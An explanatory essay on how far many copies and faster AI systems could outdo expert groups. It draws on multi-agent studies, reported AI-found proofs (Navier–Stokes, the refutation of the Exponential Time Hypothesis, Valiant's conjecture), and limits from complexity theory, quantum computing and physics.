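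Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models, in 260 combinations with matched computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better at financial analysis, because members could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a wall, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. In a team of three, one member looked up the recipe and another checked supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third did any necessary work. Across all the tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average.

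Kim and colleagues also found that doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of exchanges needed. They concluded that when a team with a fixed token budget grows beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left for its own reasoning. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, so the result is weak evidence about what a company could do with billions. The models also date from 2025. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 12 hours, and teams of ten did well.

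Training can make models better at working together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run a small organisation in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists, all of them copies of the same model. Working this way raised its score on a set of olympiad-style proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. Two models without this training did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. But the copies mostly saved time, since a single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's overall gain and took about three times as long.

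None of these teams comes close to a million members. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents and found that the models it used were largely unable to coordinate in groups of 50 or 100. An AGI should do better, because it could do most human cognitive work, including much of the work of managing people. Genewein and colleagues add that an AGI in charge of a company could talk to every worker directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. That is plausible, but nobody has tested such a system.

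### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known effort of this kind concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI says the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. It also says, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million books.

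If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have done 100 years of continuous work in under four days. But the result doesn't show what copies of a median-level system could do alone. OpenAI describes the underlying model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, and switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. Its staff also gave the agents a solution to the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. The result also doesn't show how much the 10,000 copies added beyond speed, because a single agent with the same guidance might have found the proof given enough time.

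The evidence that the proof is correct is strong. OpenAI's agents spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says such a check all but guarantees correctness. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has published the Lean files so that anyone can repeat the check. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. In September, Quanta Magazine described the result as awaiting further scrutiny, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone but said only that the problem "may" have been resolved.

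The proof relies on an external force acting on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. Another article in Scientific American says that many experts had in mind a version without such a force, and that the method may not extend to that version.

The credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on these equations with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies using their work and says its model solved the Euler problem independently, by different means, but it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models. Either way, the approach came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the agents very quickly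 completed a line of research that people had begun.

### Where copies alone could pass expert groups

Copies are most useful when a task allows many separate attempts and a computer can tell which ones succeed. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three million have about a 95% chance. More copies don't help if every copy lacks an idea the task requires, because each attempt then has no chance of success.

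The number of attempts needed also depends on whether a computer can check partial progress. Suppose a solution takes three steps, and an attempt at each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If a computer can check only the finished solution, the copies need about a billion attempts on average. If it can check each step before the copies move on to the next, they need about 3,000. Lean allows this kind of checking when mathematicians have already divided a proof into smaller claims, because it can check each claim separately.

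Much software work has these features too. Each search for a security flaw is largely separate from the others, and a test can confirm whether the flaw is real. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI effort that found and checked nearly a thousand such flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, and another that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Enough copies of a system no better than a good specialist could outdo 20,000 experts at such work. Copies of a median-level system could not, because most people have no realistic chance of finding a flaw in the Linux kernel. But the first AGI would probably have this expertise, since current models already write software well.

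Copies would help much less in fields where people have to judge whether an idea is good, or where the answer depends on slow experiments. They might also fail where progress requires a new concept. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a current kind of model trained only on writing from before Newton could derive general relativity, and a million copies of it would have learned from the same books. Genewein and colleagues still think a large collective might get past such a barrier when a single system could not, but they have no experiment to support this.

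Copies alone could therefore allow AI to outperform large groups of experts at finding software flaws, optimising code and completing proofs whose outline is already known. Developing a new drug would also require faster trials, and founding a new branch of physics would probably require a more capable individual system.

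## How much does more speed help on a hard problem?

Adding copies of a system and speeding up each copy both increase the number of computation steps that can be run in a given time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would multiply the number of steps by a million in six years. Even if the work divides perfectly among the copies, the benefit depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

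### What a millionfold speed-up buys

If the work needed to solve a problem of size *n* grows as *n*², a computer made a million times faster can solve problems 1,000 times as large in the same time, because 1,000² is a million. If the work grows as *n*³, the problems can be 100 times as large. But if the work doubles with each additional unit of size, the speed-up adds only about 20 units, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by 1,048,576. A computer that could just manage to try every combination of 60 true-or-false variables could manage 80 after the speed-up. To reach 120, it would have to be about 10¹⁸ times as fast as it was originally, which would take 18 years if speed grew tenfold each year.

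The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in about a million steps, and in a million times as many:

| Steps the problem takes | Largest size at first | Largest size after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *n*³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2^√*n* | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2ⁿ | 20 | 40 |

The row with 2^√*n* describes a hypothetical algorithm. The speed-up raises √*n* from 20 to 40, so *n* goes from 400 to 1,600. Such an algorithm would be worth far more than faster hardware. In the time that a 2ⁿ algorithm takes for 60 variables, it could handle 3,600 on the same computer. (The 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI claimed in October 2026 would also beat exponential growth, but by much less.)

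Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives growth rates for two NP-hard problems. The best algorithms for the travelling-salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case for *n* places, so a computer a million times faster could handle about 20 more places in the same time. Trying every tour is less efficient, and the same speed-up would raise the limit from 20 places to only 24. For Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, the best algorithms take roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n* numbers, so the list could be about 40 numbers longer.

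How much a speed-up helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes *n*² steps for a system of size *n*, a trillionfold speed-up lets it handle systems a million times as large. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speed-up adds only about 40 units to the size it can handle. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes and disputes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, uses chemistry to argue that speed achieves little. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet modelling molecules is still hard. But Naam also says the steps in chemistry's fastest methods grow as *n*², though these methods are the least accurate.

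A machine can solve some problems that have only a few dozen more variables than a person could handle. Someone who checks one combination a second can try every setting of 17 yes-or-no variables in a 40-hour week. A computer that checks a billion a second can do the same for 47 variables, which would take the person more than four million years of nonstop work. Gwern points out that complexity theory deliberately ignores such differences in speed.

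Genewein and colleagues think that just adding computing power to exhaustive search fails almost everywhere, including in chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A millionfold speed-up therefore lets the search look less than four moves further ahead. *Alpha-beta pruning*, a method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, reduces the multiplier to about six at best, in which case the same speed-up adds nearly eight moves.

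### Limits that mathematicians have proved

Some problems can't be solved at any speed. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the *halting problem*. Suppose such a program, H, existed. It could be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts a stop, and stops if H predicts that the program runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H can't exist.

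Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what a program computes. But the theorems rule out only a method that works for all programs. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people have usually known how well-designed programs work, or at least how they are supposed to work.

The halting problem also limits what anyone can prove. If a computer could list a set of axioms that led only to true conclusions and settled whether every program stops, it could solve the halting problem by checking all possible proofs in turn until it found the one it needed. No computer can do this, so any set of true axioms that a computer can list must leave some of these questions open. Kurt Gödel had already proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms a computer can list, if it covers basic arithmetic, leaves some statements about whole numbers unsettled.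 A faster computer would check the proofs sooner, but it still couldn't settle these questions from the same axioms.

These theorems also restrict people if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain. Genewein and colleagues note that most scientists, though not all, accept that computers could in principle simulate physical processes in general. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

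Other problems are solvable, but only slowly. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs given substantially more time can solve some problems that no program can solve in less, a result called the *time hierarchy theorem*. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps on an input of length *n*, but no program can solve them in *n*² steps. The proof resembles Turing's. A program with the longer time limit takes the text of any program with the shorter limit, runs that program on its own text, and gives the opposite answer. Every program with the shorter limit therefore disagrees with it on at least one input. The theorem also implies that some solvable problems take more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

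In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from any given chess position on an *n*-by-*n* board takes exponential time. "Exponential" is used loosely here to mean 2 raised to some fixed power of *n*, such as √*n*. No mind can avoid this, however clever. But the result is about how the work grows as the board gets larger. On the ordinary 64-square board, a large enough table of positions would give every answer immediately, and a program can beat every human player without playing perfectly.

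Anthropic and OpenAI say they have recently proved a further limit, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. According to the proofs, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The result is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

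OpenAI also claims to have found exactly how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables must grow as *n* increases. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) gives the rate as *n* to the power 9/4, so a millionfold speed-up would allow tables with about 460 times as many rows and columns. Aaronson had not expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now assumes that proofs released by the two companies are correct unless he learns otherwise, though he thinks people may need years to understand them.

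### Limits that depend on conjectures

Adams calls computational hardness a matter of "settled theorems", although he concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. The settled part, as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity, is that either all of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems that are also in NP) have fast algorithms or none do.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch explains why he believes that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. Many people have looked for one and failed, but he doesn't count that as mathematical evidence. He gives more weight to the argument that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would make every problem in NP easy, though he doesn't consider that a proof either. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to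 95% after the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point because of the proofs about the permanent.

Even if P equaled NP, the practical benefit might be small. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size ten. A millionfold speed-up would increase the size of problem it can solve in a given time by only about 15%.

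Some of the tasks that seem central to intelligence are hard in this conditional sense. One is *planning*, which means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that a standard form of planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This form of planning has no polynomial-time algorithm if PSPACE is larger than P, which is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP because PSPACE includes all of NP.

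Some plans also take exponential time to carry out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575 moves and 40 need about a trillion. A robot that became a million times as fast could move 40 discs in about the time it once needed for 20. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and it applies even though a child can learn the rule for solving the puzzle.

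Another conditionally hard task is working out exact probabilities from many connected facts. A doctor who considers 30 diseases, each of which a patient may or may not have, faces more than a billion combinations. The doctor could consider the diseases one at a time if they were unrelated and each had its own symptoms, but diseases often influence each other and share symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding exact probabilities in networks of such connections is NP-hard in general.

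### When good answers are hard too

Settling for less than the best answer doesn't always make a problem easy. In MAX-3SAT, a variant of 3-SAT, the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. Each condition involves three different variables, and only one of their eight possible settings breaks it. Setting every variable by coin toss therefore meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. A program can guarantee at least this many by fixing the variables one at a time, always picking the value that gives the higher average if the remaining variables are set by coin toss.

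In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even on lists for which some setting meets every condition. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee to meet even 88% of the conditions on every such list, which is only slightly more than coin tossing achieves. This result concerns the worst case, and programs often do much better on the lists that people want to solve.

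Other NP-hard problems are easier to approximate. Adams mentions the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items to pack in a bag with a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time program can always come within 1% of its value. We therefore can't tell how good a quick answer can be just from knowing that a task is NP-hard.

For many problems, the best possible guarantee depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose someone wants to split a network's members into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the highest possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard.

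OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, while three computer scientists were racing to publish a milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). A computer has checked the proof in Lean, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had not yet understood it. If the proof is correct, the 87.8% limit depends only on P ≠ NP.

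### What quantum computers would add

A quantum computer would speed up exhaustive search, but much less than people often suppose. It can hold a combination of all *N* options at once, but measuring it returns only one, at random. In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to raise the chance of getting the right one. Each option starts with an *amplitude* of 1/√*N*, and the probability of measuring it is the amplitude squared, or 1/*N*. Each step of Grover's algorithm adds at most about 2/√*N* to the right option's amplitude, so bringing it close to 1 takes roughly √*N* steps. For a million options, the algorithm needs about 785 steps, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 on average.

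Grover's algorithm can search the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* true-or-false variables in about 2^(*n*/2) steps, the square root of the number of combinations. If a quantum computer could run as many steps a second as an ordinary one, it could search the combinations of about 120 variables in the time the ordinary one takes for 60. Making both a million times faster would add about 40 variables for the quantum computer and 20 for the ordinary one. The work would still grow exponentially with *n*, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm that can only check options does substantially better than Grover's.

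Larger speed-ups require a problem with the right structure. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring a number, for example, uses a repeating pattern in the powers of another number. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, obtained with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude, that rules out one kind of large speed-up. The proof covers yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. For most such strings, a quantum computer can't answer by examining far fewer bits than an ordinary computer would.

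Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. He adds that the result does not affect Shor's algorithm or the use of quantum computers to simulate physics and chemistry.

### Limits from physics

Physics also limits how many steps a computer can run. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Bremermann's limit* caps processing speed at about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram of matter.

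Suppose a computer tries to break a code by testing every possible 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If the computer works at room temperature and erases only one bit per key, it needs at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, so the search would use the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Cooling the computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero would reduce the minimum energy by a factor of about 100.

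Bremermann's limit constrains the search less than energy does. At one bit per key, a one-kilogram computer running at the limit would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years for the search, but one with the mass of the Earth would need less than three minutes. A computer could in principle avoid most of the energy use by taking only reversible steps, so that it rarely erases anything, but such computers are still experimental.

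Grover's algorithm would reduce the search to about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, one quantum computer would still need more than 8 × 10²¹ years. A million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only 1,000 times sooner, a smaller gain than sharing gives in ordinary search.

These figures apply only when an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and some codes allow a shortcut. An attacker can try to break the widely used RSA code, for instance, by factoring a large number, which takes far fewer steps than testing every key of the same length. In December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, US government agencies and companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon urged a rapid move to codes designed to resist quantum computers, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

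### What the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues collect the main limits on superintelligence in a table:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computation takes, how fast matter can compute, and how much information fits in a given space |
| Real time | How soon results arrive from experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, and from large simulations |
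| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible, and how much time, energy and material it takes to make them |
| Ignorance | How well anyone can predict or control events with incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | What a computer can work out in practice, though often only in the worst case |
| Logic | What anyone can compute or prove at all |

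Gaps in our knowledge can limit prediction in the same way that exponential growth limits search, and more computing power can't fill those gaps. If small errors in the starting measurements of a system double every day, making those measurements a million times as precise extends a useful forecast by only 20 days.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the limits in their table rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal. Their examples are "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. Complexity theory would rule out a cure for ageing only if every possible cure required solving a hard problem. Nobody has shown this, and a researcher might find a cure by luck. The physical limits don't settle whether a brain can be simulated either. A real brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly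 allows whatever processing it does, but nobody knows how much detail a simulation would have to include.

Adams is right that no entity can get around all hard problems by being clever. Proofs show that speed alone doesn't give people or machines optimal answers to every problem. But Aaronson argues, in a passage Gwern quotes, that to outdo people, machines would only need imperfect methods that work better than the ones people inherited from evolution.

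## Could a more capable system overturn the hardness assumptions?

No researcher, however capable, can make a hard problem easy. If P and NP differ, they differ for every machine. But nobody has proved most of the limits that sceptics cite, and a better researcher might discover that one of them doesn't exist, or prove that it does. In October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently found algorithms that contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and, a few weeks later, proved several new limits.

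Theorists rely on conjectures because proving a problem hard means ruling out every efficient program for it, including programs that use ideas nobody has had yet. Michael Sipser of MIT, who spent years on P versus NP in the 1980s, says in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that there is "no road map" for solving it.

### Five possible worlds

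In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard the problems in NP are. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve and then revealing an answer that the class can easily check.

| World | How hard NP problems are | What the teacher can do |
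|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss quickly finds any answer the class can check |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | Find a problem that stumps Gauss, but only by searching about as long as he needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard on average, but nobody can quickly make up a hard problem together with its answer | Stump Gauss, but not reveal the answer |
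| Minicrypt | Hard on average, and people can quickly make up hard problems with answers | Stump Gauss and reveal the answer |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt, and two strangers can also agree on a secret in public | Tell a classmate the answer in front of Gauss without his understanding it |

Algorithmica would be the best world for anyone trying to build a superintelligence. If the fast algorithm took only *n*² or *n*³ steps, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, or the simplest program that reproduces a set of data. People could run the same algorithm, though, and nearly all encryption would fail. Heuristica would be almost as convenient, since the hard cases would rarely turn up by themselves. A proof that planning is NP-hard would then be little guide to how well a machine could make ordinary plans.

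In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, some typical problems are hard for every system, so even a superintelligence couldn't read a well-encrypted message without the key. Banks and websites act as if we live in Cryptomania, because a secure connection usually begins with two computers agreeing on a key in public. But nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so even Algorithmica remains possible. Breaking one code wouldn't show that we live outside Cryptomania, because another might still be secure.

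### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claims

The five worlds depend on whether problems take polynomial time or longer. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is more specific about how much longer. Under ETH, there is some positive number *d* for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in 2^(*dn*) steps. Refuting it would require showing that such an algorithm exists for every positive *d*, however small. An algorithm that took 2^(0.001*n*) steps would be a major advance, but it wouldn't refute ETH, because the hypothesis could still hold for a smaller *d*.

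The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview by the news agency AFP, describes the hypothesis as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. That is wrong for 3-SAT, where a simple method does better. Only one of the eight settings of a condition's three variables violates it, so a program can pick a condition, try the other seven settings, and repeat with the next unsettled condition. For 60 variables this leaves at most 7²⁰ combinations (about 8 × 10¹⁶), roughly a fourteenth of the full 2⁶⁰. The best methods known before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* variables, or fewer than ten million steps for 60 variables, ignoring smaller factors. Since 1.307ⁿ is about 2^(0.386*n*), ETH meant only that better methods could not bring 0.386 arbitrarily close to zero.

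The press description better fits a stronger conjecture, the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH). It concerns *k*-SAT, in which each condition can involve up to *k* variables. According to *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, known methods achieve a saving in the exponent that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. Under SETH, for any saving, however small, there is a *k* at which no algorithm achieves it. With long enough conditions, a program would therefore do hardly better than trying everything.

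If ETH is false, SETH is false too, because a program can turn long conditions into short ones. For example, "*p* or *q* or *r* or *s* or *t*" becomes three conditions with two new variables: "*p* or *q* or *x*", "not *x* or *r* or *y*", and "not *y* or *s* or *t*". A list can have so many conditions that the new variables would far outnumber the original ones. But Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane proved that a program can first split any such list into 2^(*en*) shorter lists, with *e* as small as anyone likes, so that each has at most *C* × *n* conditions for some constant *C*. If *C* were 10 and each condition had five variables, each shorter list would have at most 21*n* variables after the conversion. If ETH is false, 3-SAT with *n* variables can be solved in 2^(*dn*) steps for any *d* above zero, so *d* can be small enough to offset the factor of 21. Solving all the shorter lists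 therefore takes far fewer steps than SETH allows.

Researchers have used both conjectures to show that other problems are hard. *(Strong) Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, uses the *dominating set* problem as an example. The problem is like asking whether *k* fire stations can be placed among *n* towns so that every town has a station or borders a town that has one. Trying every group of *k* towns takes roughly *n* to the power *k* steps. If P and NP differ, no fixed power of *n* is enough for every *k*. ETH implies that the power must grow in proportion to *k*, and SETH implies that it can't be noticeably smaller than *k*.

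With 1,000 towns and nine stations, trying every group takes about 10²⁷ steps, ignoring smaller factors. A method whose exponent grew only as the square root of the number of stations, *k*, would take about a billion. ETH rules out such a method, but P ≠ NP alone does not. If ETH is false, the method might exist, but somebody would still have to find it. Comparing two strands of DNA of length *n* letter by letter takes about *n*² steps, and SETH implies that no method can do much better. If SETH is false, the argument for that limit fails, but somebody would still have to find a faster method.

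### The October refutations

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released the paper *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. Both companies say their models found the proof on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm as counting exactly how many settings meet all the conditions, for conditions of any fixed length, using only a polynomial amount of memory. The count shows whether any solution exists, so the algorithm also solves 3-SAT. Its running time is *subexponential*, which means that for every positive *d*, it takes fewer than 2^(*dn*) steps once *n* is large enough. Because the algorithm also handles longer conditions, it contradicts SETH directly, without the conversion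 described above.

Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification, and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Williams told GeekWeek's source that OpenAI should have let a group of academics choose the reviewers. His objection is reasonable, though the risk of OpenAI choosing them is smaller than usual because anyone can download both proofs and check them by computer.

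The organisers disagree about how surprising the result is. In The Standard, Paturi says he was surprised at first, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they thought of it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH.

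The reviewers had published no verdict by early December, but Eurasia Review notes that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released a preprint on 25 November with another argument against ETH. Given the two machine-checked proofs and this further argument from outside the companies, ETH is very probably false.

### Why no solver became faster

A subexponential algorithm eventually takes fewer steps than trying every combination, but the problem may have to be very large first. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^(1000√*n*) steps for *n* variables. For 100 variables it takes 2^10,000 steps, while trying every combination takes 2^100. The two methods are equal at a million variables, where each takes 2^1,000,000 steps, a number with about 300,000 digits. Beyond that the algorithm is faster by a growing factor, but no computer could finish either calculation.

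Reports disagree about how large a problem must be before the new algorithms match exhaustive search. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, writes that Anthropic's analysis puts the point beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, cites outside estimates of about 10²³⁸⁹ variables for the Lean-checked version of OpenAI's algorithm. GeekWeek gives only ten million. These figures may refer to different algorithms or to different bounds on their running time, and the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure is second-hand.

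None of the new algorithms helps in practice. If one only catches up with exhaustive search at ten million variables, both take 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps at that size. That number has about three million digits, and a computer a million times faster would remove only six of them. The problems would have to be even larger before the new algorithms beat the older methods that take 1.307ⁿ steps, which are already faster than exhaustive search. Programs that check chip designs handle problems far smaller than any of these, so they gain nothing from the new algorithms.

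Impagliazzo tells The Standard that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and might eventually help scientists analyse data. He says the current result does not threaten security but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. That is possible, but a practical method would have to be faster on problems with hundreds or thousands of variables, and the refutation of ETH does not imply that such a method exists.

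### New limits in November

The new limit on calculating the permanent comes from proofs of *Valiant's conjecture* that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 23 November. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, differ. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that can be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

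The permanent of a two-by-two table, *ad* + *bc*, looks almost the same as its determinant, *ad* − *bc*. For a table with 13 rows and columns, both are sums of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. But the determinant has a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it. For example, the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. Subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the second row into (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. A computer can create zeros this way to find the determinant of the larger table with several hundred multiplications. The same subtraction changes the small table's permanent from 10 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for the permanent. The new proofs rule out any other shortcut of this kind that would compute the permanent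 in a polynomial number of steps.

This confirms a limit that most experts already believed in, but people had made slow progress towards proving it. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a similar limit for calculations restricted to a few alternating rounds of addition and multiplication. Amir Shpilka of Tel Aviv University said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) that researchers had previously been unable to do "anything close to that". The AI systems removed the restriction five years after the 2021 proof.

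A program can do more than add and multiply, so Valiant's conjecture doesn't settle P versus NP. Eurasia Review explains the difference with the travelling salesman problem. It gives each connection between two places its own symbol, multiplies the symbols along each tour, and adds up the products for all tours. The new proofs show that calculating this sum takes more than polynomially many operations. But a program might be able to find out whether any tour is within a given limit without calculating the sum.

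The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, which reduces the count for tables with 1,024 rows and columns from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later work brought the exponent down to 2.371, and many researchers thought that it could come arbitrarily close to 2. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that an OpenAI manuscript reached 2.25 on 2 October 2026. On 24 November another OpenAI manuscript claimed that, contrary to that hope, the exponent cannot go any lower. According to this manuscript, any method needs at least half of *n* to the power 2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are not counted. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, that is about three million.

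The argument is a proof by contradiction that starts from networks that sort a list and compare neighbours to find repeats. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, if a matrix multiplication exponent below 2.25 were possible, many such networks could be compressed into one smaller than a known limit for finding repeats allows. Kasanmascheff also reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims an exponent of 2, which contradicts this claim.

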